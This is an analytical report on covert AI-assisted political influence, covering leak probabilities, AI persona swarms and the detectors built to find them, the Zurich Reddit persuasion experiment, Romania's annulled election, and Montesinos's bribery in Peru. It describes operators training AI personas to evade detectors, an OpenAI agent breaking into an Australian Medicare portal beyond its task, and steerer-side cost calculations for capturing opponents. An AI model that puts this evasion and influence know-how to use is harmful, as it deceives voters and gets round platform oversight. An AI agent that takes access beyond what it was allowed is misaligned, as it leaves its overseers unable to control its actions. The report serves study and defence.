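A human operation with hundreds of staff has hundreds of people who might talk. The physicist David Robert Grimes put this into a formula in 2016, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of revealing it in a year, the chance that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

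He estimated p from three real exposures: the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study and a scandal over FBI forensic evidence. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people has roughly a 4 per cent chance of coming out in ten years. A secret that needed 400,000 people, such as a faked moon landing, would probably come out within four years.

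Critics pointed out that all three secrets had already come out, so they are weak evidence of how often secrets in general come out. They also noted that Grimes counted whole workforces as knowing the secret. For the surveillance programme he used about 30,000 people, and if only 3,000 knew of it, the rate per person would be about ten times higher. When members of the group died over time, his original formula could also show a fall in the chance that the secret had *ever* come out, which is impossible.

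The formula gives implausibly low estimates for influence operations. It gives a team of 100 a 0.04 per cent chance of a leak in a year, which is hard to reconcile with how often insiders and stolen files have exposed such teams. Grimes's three cases involved government employees bound by discipline or loyalty, whereas influence operations hire contractors, underpay them and keep written records. His basic point that a leak is more likely when more people are involved still holds. An AI system that replaces most of a team removes most of the people who might talk, although it may leave a complete record of the work on a developer's servers.

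Leaks can reveal steering systems, as happened with the Chinese company GoLaxy. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of its internal documents. The documents set out a system for closed-loop steering by AI, which would collect data on individuals, build profiles of them, write tailored posts, publish them through realistic fake accounts and adjust as people responded. The files included profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Goldstein and Benson connected the company's work to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the documents did not show that anyone had used the system on Americans. GoLaxy denied running a bot network.

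The leak exposed GoLaxy without any analyst having to recognise one of its posts, so better imitation of human writing would not have prevented the exposure. The leak is mostly evidence of the company's ambitions. A sales document describes what a company wants customers to believe its product can do, so an assessor should treat it much like the inflated reports from Dark Clark.

A theft can have the same effect as a leak. In November 2026, hackers published files from the laptop of John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia. Researchers connect his fake news sites to the Russian network Storm-1516. Cybernews' *Leak reveals how former US marine tried to trick Claude* quotes one of his prompts, in which he put the operation's output at 43,000 articles a month. Dougan confirmed that the material was genuine.

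### Whether anyone could spot a swarm

Researchers disagree about how visible the next generation of operations will be. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes the threat as the *AI swarm*, a group of AI-controlled personas with lasting identities and memories. The personas pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little supervision and can work on several platforms.

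Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms will be hard to spot because most detectors look for accounts that are suspiciously alike, as they were in older networks that posted copied text on rigid schedules. Personas with their own voices and habits need not resemble each other, and a swarm could learn to imitate the statistical pattern of a real grassroots movement. Real movements are also coordinated and active in bursts, so a detector sensitive enough to catch the swarm may flag genuine protesters. Schroeder and colleagues base their argument on what existing technology makes possible and do not test a swarm against a detector.

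Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran a narrower test in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*. They took 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had removed and archived between 2018 and 2021, used 12 for training, and held back the other eight. They compared the fake accounts with real users who posted about the same topics at similar rates.

Tian and Rizoiu's simulated operator chooses the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model writes the text. The detector reads the account's history post by post and each time chooses to wait, flag the account or let it pass. The penalty for missing a fake account is twice that for flagging a real user. In nine versions of the contest, the operator and detector trained in turn. The operators started with different habits and aimed to avoid detection, gain engagement or do both. In a tenth version, only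 the detector trained. Tian and Rizoiu then ranked the operators by how often all the detectors missed them, and trained one final detector on the operators in order from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Measure | Detector trained only on the archives | Detector trained on adaptive operators |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive operators missed | 43% | 15% |
| Real users falsely flagged | 12% | 10% |
| Accuracy score on unfamiliar state actors | 0.62 | 0.81 |
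| Worst miss rate after a new operator trains against it | 81% | 23% |

F1, the accuracy score, combines false alarms and misses, and guessing would score about 0.5 here. For the bottom row, Tian and Rizoiu stopped updating each detector and let a new operator practise evading it for 100 rounds. By the end, a detector trained only on old campaigns missed most of these operators, while the one trained against changing opponents still caught at least three-quarters.

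They also found that seeking an audience can make operators easier to detect. As operators trained for engagement alone, a fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92, because they took up the rapid, emotional reposting that earlier campaigns had been caught doing. But one operator that had first practised evasion later gained some engagement while losing little of its ability to hide.

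The 15 per cent improvement was measured only against the same operators that the final detector had trained on. On unfamiliar state actors, an existing method called IOHunter, which also uses the connections between accounts, scored 0.79, so the new detector's advantage there could be due to chance. All the operators were simulated and learned from archives that predate modern chatbots. After every attempt, they were told whether the detector had flagged them, while a real operator may not know why a post failed or whether a platform has noticed.

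A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would also be far too high for automatic bans. If 1,000 of a platform's million accounts were fake, a detector with these error rates would flag about 850 of them, along with 99,900 real accounts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would be fake. Investigators can use such flags to decide where to look, but a flag is not good evidence by itself.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Schroeder and colleagues call for defenders to test detectors against simulated swarms, and Tian and Rizoiu have done something close to that for single accounts. Neither group has measured whether a well-disguised swarm leaves evidence of *coordination*. Its personas must promote the same aim to have any effect, but a party's real supporters do that too. Until somebody tests this, an assessor should not assume that AI personas are undetectable, or that a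 detector with a good score on old Twitter accounts will find them.

Speed of adaptation may decide whether and when an operation is detected. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognised their malicious software and rebuilt it until none did. A spy can run that test in private, but someone steering a political system has less evidence of detection if a platform limits an account's reach without saying so.

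### Four months on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not. On some accounts, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another AI guessed the recipient's age, sex and politics from their past posts so the comment could be tailored to them.

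The researchers reported that users never voiced suspicion that these accounts were AI. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March, and the moderators told the forum in April. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, later said that the company had detected many of the fake accounts. This suggests that the platform's systems were better at detection than the forum's users, but a platform can remove an account as spam without discovering who is behind it or why.

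Users were angry that strangers had experimented on them, and the moderators made an ethics complaint. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers had claimed in a draft that the AI changed minds three to six times as often as people did, but they agreed not to publish.

If none of the operation's 1,700 comments exposed it to the forum's users, the chance that any one comment would do so was probably below one in 570, the usual 95 per cent limit for an event that has never occurred. The true chance could be far lower, so this limit can't predict whether a longer operation would be caught. An operation with 5,000 comments would almost certainly be caught if the chance per comment were one in 570, but would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being caught if it were one in 100,000. The estimate also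 comes from a forum where strangers expect long, polite arguments, which makes it easy for a chatbot to blend in.

### The operations nobody caught

Almost everything known about covert influence comes from operations that were caught, so this evidence can easily be misleading. OpenAI alone had disrupted and reported over 40 networks of all kinds by October 2025.

If 50 of 100 operations are careless, with a 10 per cent monthly chance of detection, and 50 are careful, with a 1 per cent chance, opponents will find about 36 careless ones and six careful ones in a year. Anyone who studies those 42 will conclude that operators are mostly careless, although about three-quarters of the 58 still running are careful. Fast Company's article mentions a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT. Researchers found it because some bots had posted the chatbot's refusals by mistake. The same search would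 have missed a network whose operators checked its posts.

Undetected operations may stay hidden because hardly anyone saw them, since an operation that reaches millions of people gives more of them a chance to notice. They are therefore not necessarily more successful than known ones. Someone who judges only from known cases will probably overestimate how careless operators are, but may overestimate or underestimate their influence.

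An assessor can roughly estimate how many operations remain undetected by comparing independent lists. Suppose one team finds 20 operations and another finds 15, with five on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's cases. If it has also found a quarter of all operations, the total is about 60. The two teams together have found 30, so about 30 remain undetected. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the teams share tips, or both miss the same careful operators, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

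Planted tests would give better estimates. A platform could let an outside team run a harmless campaign of known size, with consent from the people who see it, and record how long the platform's staff and independent researchers take to find it. The start date would be known, and the results would include campaigns that nobody detected. Zurich's researchers accidentally produced a little of this information, but they did not have consent from the people who saw their campaign.

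## Estimating what exposure costs the steerer

Detection alone may do the steerer little harm. Most of the damage comes with exposure, which can make the steerer lose accounts, audience trust or other means of influence, and can also bring backlash or an institutional response. An assessor should estimate each of these effects separately because one can occur without the others. For example, a platform can remove ten thousand accounts without changing voters' minds, and a court can annul a vote while the winner remains popular.

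### Losing the means of influence

Lost accounts are usually the easiest thing to replace. In October 2019 Facebook removed three Russian-backed networks aimed at African countries including Libya, Mozambique and Sudan. According to *Leaks, Lies, and Altered Tape*, they were linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, whom the United States had already indicted over the Internet Research Agency's interference in the 2016 election, so the indictment evidently had not stopped him. The Russian operation Stop News also came back after OpenAI exposed it, though with hardly any audience. AI should make rebuilding even easier, since it can write a new persona's whole history in minutes.

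Trust takes longer to rebuild. The news outlets that printed articles by Iran's invented journalists will probably check the next unknown freelancer more carefully, and a reader who knows who is behind a message may discount it. *Is sunlight the best counterintelligence technique?* (2023) examined how American intelligence agencies exposed covert Russian activities before the 2020 election, and found strong evidence that exposure blunted the effects of those activities on the public. Blunting a campaign removes its gain, but exposure must also bring a backlash or a penalty to leave the steerer worse off than if it had done nothing.

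### What voters say when they learn of interference

Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, tested how Americans react to news that a foreign country has taken sides in their election. In March and April 2018 they asked 2,948 adults to read an invented account of the 2024 presidential election. Each person read a randomly assigned version in which a foreign country (China, Turkey or Pakistan) stayed out, endorsed a candidate, endorsed one and threatened consequences if that candidate lost, or took action to help one. They also randomly varied which party's candidate the country favoured, and that candidate always won.

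*What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (Tomz and Weeks, 2019) reported that 5 per cent of participants disapproved of the country's behaviour when it stayed out. The table shows how much higher disapproval was in the other versions.

| What the foreign country did | Rise in disapproval, in points |
|---|---|
| Endorsed a candidate | 35 |
| Endorsed a candidate and made a threat | 52 |
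| Spread damaging but true information | 75 |
| Spread lies | 81 |
| Hacked voting machines | 85 |
| Gave money | 86 |

Much of the reaction depended on party loyalty. Democrats' disapproval rose by 53 points when the country endorsed the Republican, but by only 26 when it endorsed the Democrat. For threats, the figures were 71 and 38. Endorsements and threats favouring the Republican also lowered Democrats' trust in the election and faith in democracy by 22 to 45 points, while those favouring the Democrat barely changed either. Republicans showed much the same bias towards their own candidate. Neither party's supporters wanted a military response, even when their own side was the target.

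The experiment measured opinions of the foreign country and of the election, but it could not show whether exposure loses the favoured candidate votes, because that candidate had already won. Tomz and Weeks came closer to that question in 2023 with experiments in a nationally representative survey, described in the University at Buffalo's *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*. In their scenarios, a presidential candidate asked a foreign country for help, such as advertisements or an investigation of the opponent. Even when the facts were certain, 73 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans still preferred their own party's candidate. Some of the remaining quarter would have deserted the candidate anyway, so the request itself drove away only part of that group.

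Those who did leave were mostly moderates, along with some party supporters who found the request too offensive to overlook. They punished a candidate more for approaching China or Russia than for approaching Canada or Britain, and more for promising a favour in return. They were more lenient when party leaders defended the candidate or cast doubt on the facts. A few defectors can decide a close election. If a party's supporters make up 45 per cent of voters and one in twenty of them switches to the rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by 4.5 percentage points.

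### Why open interventions can still help

The historical record mostly suggests that open support from a foreign government helps the candidate it backs, which would not happen if exposure reliably repelled voters. Levin (2016) found that when a great power intervened in an election, the side it backed gained about 3 per cent of the vote on average. Open interventions helped significantly more than covert ones, yet about 68 per cent of the 117 American and Soviet or Russian interventions he counted between 1946 and 2000 were covert.

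Founding elections were an exception. *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a book chapter that tests the same ideas, found that interventions in these elections usually hurt the favoured side and reduced its share of the vote by 6.7 per cent on average.

Tomz and Weeks's results are compatible with Levin's, because a voter can dislike a foreign government's conduct and still vote for the candidate it supports. Open interventions also give voters a practical reason to go along, since they may want foreign funding even if they resent a threat to cut it. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* describes the usual method as a public statement of preference accompanied by a threat, such as a cut in funding, or a promise of more funding.

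However, foreign governments don't choose at random where to intervene openly. A party that expected a backlash would ask its foreign friends to keep quiet, so open interventions probably happen mostly where voters will tolerate them. Levin's average therefore doesn't show that a covert campaign would have done just as well if it had been open from the start, or what happens when voters discover a deception.

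Backlash is most likely when the facts are clear before the vote, the helper is a hostile power, and the favoured side's own leaders refuse to defend it. It also requires voters willing to change sides. Little backlash is likely when loyal partisans decide the election, when politicians can plausibly dispute the evidence, or when the helper is a popular ally. None of these studies tested how people react to learning that an AI system had tried to steer them. The anger on Reddit after the Zurich experiment suggests they would mind, but those users had no partisan reason to forgive it.

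### Romania's cancelled election

Călin Georgescu, an independent, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with 22.94 per cent. He was a nationalist critic of NATO and the European Union, and had campaigned mostly online. According to Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan*, polls two weeks earlier had put Georgescu at about 3 per cent. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European, came second with 19.17 per cent and qualified for the runoff, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

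| Date | Days after the vote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2024 | 4 | The national defence council meets and reports cyberattacks and favourable treatment of Georgescu on TikTok |
| 2 December | 8 | The Constitutional Court confirms the first-round result after a recount |
| 4 December | 10 | President Klaus Iohannis declassifies the council's intelligence files |
| 6 December | 12 | The Court annuls the whole election, two days before the runoff |
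| March 2025 | About 105 | The electoral bureau refuses to let Georgescu stand again, and the Court agrees |
| 18 May 2025 | 175 | Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, wins the rerun |

The declassified files came from the domestic and foreign intelligence services, the interior ministry and the state communications service. They described a coordinated online campaign for Georgescu and undeclared money behind it, as Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) recounts. Some assessments pointed to a possible state actor and to similarities with Russian methods, but the files did not publicly establish who had given the orders. The communications service found no unauthorised changes to election data, according to the chronology in *2 ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026). The suspicion was therefore that someone had covertly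 influenced voters, and none of these agencies claimed that anyone had altered the count.

Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff when the Constitutional Court stopped it. In the first round of the rerun, on 4 May 2025, George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, won 41 per cent, and Nicușor Dan came second with 21. Dan then won the second round by 53.6 per cent to 46.4.

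### What investigators have established

HotNews.ro's *Nicușor Dan* reports Dan's November 2026 account of the Court's three grounds for the annulment. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, although a campaign of that size plainly cost money. His promotional material came from several sources and carried none of the labels the law requires. There were also serious signs that somebody had manipulated social media on his behalf. Dan acknowledged that the Court could not have analysed the signs of manipulation properly in 24 hours, but said TikTok later reported 27,000 coordinated accounts.

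The Court's reasoning does not mention Russia. In a post quoted by *Руско влияние от поне 10 години* (2026), Dan explained that the annulment did not depend on whether a state or somebody else was behind the digital campaign. Hiding its identity may therefore not protect a steerer's result, because opponents who can prove undeclared spending may never need to prove who ordered it or how many votes it changed.

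The evidence of a Russian role has grown since the vote. In *Un nou raport despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale va fi publicat în 2026* (Scarlat, 2026), Dan says prosecutors have shown that Russian advertising agencies worked for Georgescu. HotNews.ro's *Raportul privind anularea alegerilor, „într-un termen rezonabil”, anunță Nicușor Dan* reports that the presidency's October 2025 analysis also claims documented links between Russia and Georgescu's main collaborators. However, Dan won the presidency in the rerun, so he is not a neutral source on the evidence. He was still promising a full report in late 2026, after changing or abandoning at least six deadlines for it. Adevărul's *Nicușor Dan explică de ce nu a publicat raportul privind anularea alegerilor* quotes him as saying that investigators were still tracing the money.

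Georgescu is also on trial, but a conviction would not settle whether anyone steered the vote. Prosecutors say that he met Horațiu Potra, a former mercenary leader, the day after the annulment and discussed turning protests violent. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* notes that the court has not yet examined these allegations. Ernst reports in *Bucharest Court invalidates witness testimonies in coup attempt case against Călin Georgescu* that a judge threw out 17 witness statements in March 2026 because prosecutors had questioned people as witnesses and later charged them.

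### Did the institutions stop the steering?

The annulment kept Georgescu from taking office. Its supporters believe it also kept a covert campaign from choosing the president. Whether they are right depends on how many of his votes the campaign produced, and no official has published an estimate.

Georgescu finished 3.8 points ahead of Ciolacu, who came third, so losing that many points to abstention would have put the two about level. If Georgescu's support really rose from 3 per cent to 23 in two weeks, covert promotion needed to cause only about a fifth of the rise to get him into the runoff. Covert promotion plausibly made the difference, but this is unproven. The result contradicted most polls and the exit polls, so the surveys may have missed support that he already had.

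Critics see the annulment as an abuse that caused its own backlash against the institutions. Two months before the vote, the Court had barred another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, partly for her positions on the EU and NATO, and many nationalists therefore saw Georgescu's exclusion as part of a pattern. La Verità's *Romania, si sgretolano le accuse dietro l’annullamento delle elezioni*, which is sympathetic to Georgescu, says a report by the US House judiciary committee refuted the claims of Russian interference. In July 2026, after more than 600 complaints, Romanian prosecutors opened a criminal case about the annulment. Marica (2026), in *Romanian General Prosecutor’s Office confirms in rem investigation*, points out that the law required this step and that the case names no suspects.

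The votes offer some support for a backlash. Georgescu and Simion together won 36.8 per cent in November 2024, and Simion alone won 41 per cent in the first round of the rerun. The gain of about four points may reflect anger at the Court, but it may also reflect a different list of candidates and five months of other news. It was not enough to win Simion the presidency.

Damage to trust may have been greater than the damage at the polls. Sergiu Mişcoiu, a political scientist interviewed by Adevărul, says that Romanians had previously distrusted mainly parties, parliament and the government, and that the annulment spread this distrust to the Constitutional Court and the election authorities. He adds that international observers blamed the shortage of public information about the irregularities. Both readings can therefore be largely right. The institutions blocked a candidate who had broken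 campaign law, and they lost public trust by doing so, partly because they explained so little. A foreign steerer who wanted Georgescu as president failed, but one who mainly wanted Romanians to distrust their elections may have been fairly satisfied.

### The break-even chance of exposure

A steerer deciding whether to act has to weigh the gain from going unseen against the loss from exposure. Suppose covert steering moves the vote by g points if nobody exposes it, and exposure leaves the steerer c points worse off than if it had done nothing. If the chance of exposure is p, the expected result is

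(1 − p)·g − p·c

The steerer can expect a net gain only when the probability of exposure, p, is less than g/(g + c), where g is the gain if the steering stays hidden and c is the loss if it is exposed. With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 3, p must be below 2/5, or 40 per cent. The steerer expects to gain 1 point if p is 20 per cent and to lose 1 point if it is 60 per cent.

The answer changes a great deal with what exposure does. In each row below, unseen steering gains 2 points.

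| What exposure does | Result if exposed | Steering pays when the chance of exposure is |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the gain and costs 8 points more | −8 | Below 20% |
| Removes the gain and costs 3 points more | −3 | Below 40% |
| Costs 3 points but leaves the gain | −1 | Below 67% |
| Removes the gain and costs nothing more | 0 | Anything below 100% |
| Comes too late to change anything | +2 | Anything |

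The fourth row resembles the exposure of Russian activities in 2020, if that exposure only weakened their effect. A steerer in that position loses only the money it spent, so even a very good detector won't deter it, although exposure still protects voters.

The last row shows why timing matters. In the earlier example of a three-month campaign with three detectors, the chance of detection was 37 per cent, but the chance of detection in time to publish before the vote was only 14 per cent. If every detection led to a 3-point loss, the steerer would expect to gain about 0.2 points. If exposure after the vote did the steerer no harm, it would expect to gain 1.3 points.

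Late exposure again hurts the steerer if a court can annul the vote. Suppose the steerer expects annulment in one of every four cases of late exposure and counts it as the same 3-point loss. The expected gain then falls from 1.3 points to 1.0. The Romanian annulment may therefore deter some later steerers elsewhere, even if courts seldom annul votes.

Counting in points also hides how desperate a steerer may be. A candidate who trails by 1 point will lose if they do nothing. If steering moves the gap by 2 points, they will win if it goes unseen and lose by more if it is exposed. For somebody who cares only about winning, exposure then does no harm unless it brings a further penalty such as prison. A candidate who leads by 1 point has the opposite incentive, because they gain nothing from a bigger win and exposure could make them lose. Assessors should therefore expect more reckless steering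 from the side that is behind.

Whoever decides to steer may not be the one who suffers if the steering is exposed. A foreign government can leave its favoured candidate to face the backlash, and officials who never travel can ignore an indictment. If the aim is to divide the target country, exposure may even help, since Tomz and Weeks found that news of interference splits the public along party lines. But a domestic politician can lose power, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru after a leaked video exposed his intelligence chief's bribery.

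### How fast institutions respond

The Romanian Court acted twelve days after the vote. Australia took much longer to respond to an AI incident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent had no political aim and reached no patient records, so the case is useful here only for its timing. The dates come mainly from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

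| Date in 2026 | Days after the access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | 55 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
| 15 September | 89 | The agency that runs the portal confirms the weakness and takes it offline |
| 24 September | 98 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
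| 6 October | 110 | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

About three-quarters of the 110 days had passed before anybody outside OpenAI knew about the breach. The agency took the portal offline five days after receiving OpenAI's email, and the hearing followed three weeks later. A covert steerer would not send such an email, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

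The twelve-day figure also makes Romania's institutions look somewhat faster than they were, because it counts from the vote and the online campaign had started earlier. Everyone knew where to look because the result was a shock. A steerer who turned a predicted narrow defeat into a narrow victory would give no such signal.

A hearing is not a penalty either. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that in late September the Australian government was still preparing AI laws for 2027. New legislation therefore comes too late for a campaign of a few months, which can be interrupted only by measures that officials already have the power to take. The fastest of these are usually the ones that are easy to undo. Taking a website offline for a week does little harm if the alarm proves false, but voters cannot get back the runoff that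 was cancelled in December 2024.

### When defenders do harm

Defenders can damage an election by accusing the wrong people. Suppose investigators examine 20 campaigns, two of which use covert steering, with a test that catches 80 per cent of covert campaigns and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. On average, they would flag 1.6 covert campaigns and 1.8 honest ones, so more than half of their accusations would be false. If they accused only campaigns that were also flagged by a second, independent test of the same quality, about 12 per cent of accusations would be false, but they would catch only 64 per cent of covert campaigns, and the second test would take time.

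A court faces a similar trade-off when it considers annulling a vote. Let q be the probability that covert steering changed the result, W the harm of annulling a fair election, and S the harm of letting a stolen one stand. Annulment does less expected harm only when q is above W/(W + S). That threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 80 per cent if annulling a fair election is four times as bad. Romania's Court avoided estimating q by relying on breaches of campaign rules, which are easier to prove, but its critics wanted to know whether the steering had changed the result.

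The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, reviewed such annulments in January 2025. It said that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and on verifiable evidence, that classified intelligence should not be the only basis, and that the public must be able to understand the reasons. It did not call the Romanian decision illegal. In November 2026 the Romanian presidency conceded that the Court had ruled on incomplete evidence.

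Even true warnings can reduce trust. In the 2018 experiment, news of foreign interference made people doubt the election result and lose faith in American democracy. Readers can't immediately tell a true warning from a false one, so a steerer can exploit this effect by exaggerating its power, as the Russian operators did when they looked for incidents to claim credit for.

Vague warnings are particularly risky. The Hill's *American Voters Deserve Facts on Outside Influence on this Election* (2020) complained that American officials were warning of foreign interference while keeping the evidence secret, and that wild allegations circulated instead, such as Donald Trump's claim that other countries could print millions of postal ballots. If a warning lists accounts, payments and dates, journalists can check it and the accused can reply. But it also shows the steerer how defenders found the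 operation, so the defenders may have to find the next one by other means.

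## Checking whether opponents can be bought, weakened or replaced

All the estimates so far assume that opponents keep opposing. The forum commenter who thought active controllers could cancel a steerer's pushes made an exception for a steerer who can reliably disable those controllers. In politics, a steerer does this by capturing opponents, so an assessor needs to know which opponents someone could capture, what it would take and how long it would last.

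### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and media owners, and kept unusually good records, including receipts, signed contracts and films of many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

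| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges (a rough estimate) | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

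The last column explains much of the difference in price. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform for him. None of them could demand much, because he could always buy another member instead. But one large television channel that refused could show the whole country what the others were hiding, so each owner could demand a great deal.

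The owners were also richer than the judges, so a few thousand dollars a month might not have interested them. But their channels were deep in debt, which should have made the owners cheaper to buy. McMillan and Zoido think television was expensive mainly because of its bargaining power and its effect on the public. People have more reason to protest a government crime when they know millions saw the same broadcast than when they learn of it alone, because they can expect others to join them.

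No court would enforce these bargains, so Montesinos paid in monthly instalments, which meant everyone would lose something if a deal broke down. His contract with Channel 2 let him review each day's news before it aired. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock, and he measured how much time each channel gave to each side. This feedback let him steer the media in a closed loop, with a delay of about a day. He could also use the films against anyone who turned on him, including the president.

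Each captured institution also protected the others, an effect that an assessor will miss by scoring each institution separately. For example, honest judges could not use captured television to expose a judge who took a bribe. McMillan and Zoido argue that control of the courts would have been useless to Montesinos without control of television, which was useful alone and more useful with the courts.

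### The channel he left unpaid

Montesinos never paid Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. Its owner, the newspaper El Comercio, was financially sound and cared about its reputation, so it might have refused a bribe. He may also have thought the channel too small to matter. In one recording he dismisses El Comercio's print run of 80,000 copies and worries about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

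On 14 September 2000, three and a half months after Fujimori's re-election, the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played a video at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides for $15,000 a month. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down, but Channel N showed the tape over and over. The other channels then stopped obeying him, perhaps because too many people had already seen or heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. More than 1,400 people in Montesinos's network faced criminal charges.

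Montesinos's control had survived Channel N's earlier reporting. The channel had even broadcast an opposition press conference that Montesinos boasted "never existed" because, he said, no television channel had shown it. Independent newspapers had also reported abuses before the 2000 election. But in September the channel had a film that nobody could plausibly deny. A small outlet therefore needed strong evidence before its story could spread to a large audience, and here the evidence came from tapes Montesinos had made to hold his network together.

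The size of each bribe also reflects only how much harm Montesinos believed that opponent could do to him. He thought Channel N wasn't worth bribing, but it helped to bring him down.

### The price of silence

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, the economists Besley and Prat model a government that pays media outlets to hide bad news. Each outlet compares the payment with what it would earn by being the only one to break the story.

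Suppose the story is worth 10 million in extra sales and advertising, shared equally among the outlets that publish it. If all five outlets publish, each earns 2 million, but any one of them can earn the full 10 million if the other four have agreed to keep quiet. To silence all five, the government therefore has to pay each of them 10 million. The total is 50 million, five times what the story is worth to the whole industry.

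With n outlets, a story worth s to whoever publishes it alone, and silence worth R to the government, buying silence pays only if

n·s < R

If s is 10 million and R is 35 million, the government can afford to silence three outlets but not four. If there are four, it does best to pay none of them, because silencing three would still leave one to publish. One extra outlet can therefore protect the others from capture.

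The same reasoning applies to anyone who can publish proof, such as a platform or an AI developer. In the earlier example, a steerer who silenced two of three independent detectors still faced a 46 per cent chance of being detected within a year.

### When silence is cheaper

The rule depends on separate owners who each want the scoop and can reach the whole audience with it. The table varies these conditions while keeping the value of the story at 10 million.

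| Media market | Cost of silencing everyone |
|---|---|
| Five outlets with five owners | 50 million |
| Five outlets with one owner | 10 million |
| Five outlets that each reach a separate fifth of the audience | 10 million |
| Five outlets, one of which refuses any payment | No price is enough |

If one person owns all five outlets, they gain nothing when one beats another to the story, so one payment silences all five. Small audiences also lower the price, because an outlet that reaches only a fifth of the public can earn only 2 million from the story. The number of outlets is therefore a poor measure of how hard a country's media would be to capture. An assessor should find out who owns the outlets, how many people each one reaches and whether they can pay their bills.

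Governments can often use public money to buy opponents. Under Fujimori, the Peruvian state became the country's largest advertiser, and its advertising budget rose by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999. It also let media companies pay off tax debts by running government advertisements for free. A foreign steerer can't offer a tax break, so it has to find cash or use a local ally who holds office.

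Legal pressure can work where payment fails. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The interior ministry revoked the Peruvian citizenship of the channel's Israeli-born majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, so he could no longer legally own a television station. A compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later said he had turned down an offer of $19 million in exchange for a government veto over the news.

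Taking the channel provoked a political backlash. People demonstrated in Lima, Peru's bishops condemned the decision, and the US House of Representatives passed a resolution against it. McMillan and Zoido report that Montesinos silenced a channel in this way only once. He also needed a legal pretext and a friendly judge, so he had to capture the courts before he could use them against the media.

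### Staying in power by seeming competent

Fujimori's government is one of many that kept elections while weakening the institutions that make them fair. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes rulers of this kind, who rely mainly on convincing the public that they are competent, and less on terror. They use propaganda, and they silence the informed minority by censoring them or giving them a share of the benefits. They still use repression but try to hide it.

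Some governments of this general type have lasted for decades. Mahathir Mohamad led Malaysia for 22 years from 1981, and a single party held Mexico's presidency for 71 years until 2000. Both governments also had patronage, police and periods of strong economic growth, so their survival can't be credited to information alone.

A made-up case shows why a ruler who has captured the media would want to hide it. Suppose people think there is an even chance that their president is competent, and that a free press would have a 30 per cent chance each year of exposing an incompetent one. After five years without a scandal, people who believe the press is free should put the chance that he is competent at about 86 per cent. If they knew he had bought the press, they would learn nothing from the lack of scandal, and their estimate would stay at 50 per cent.

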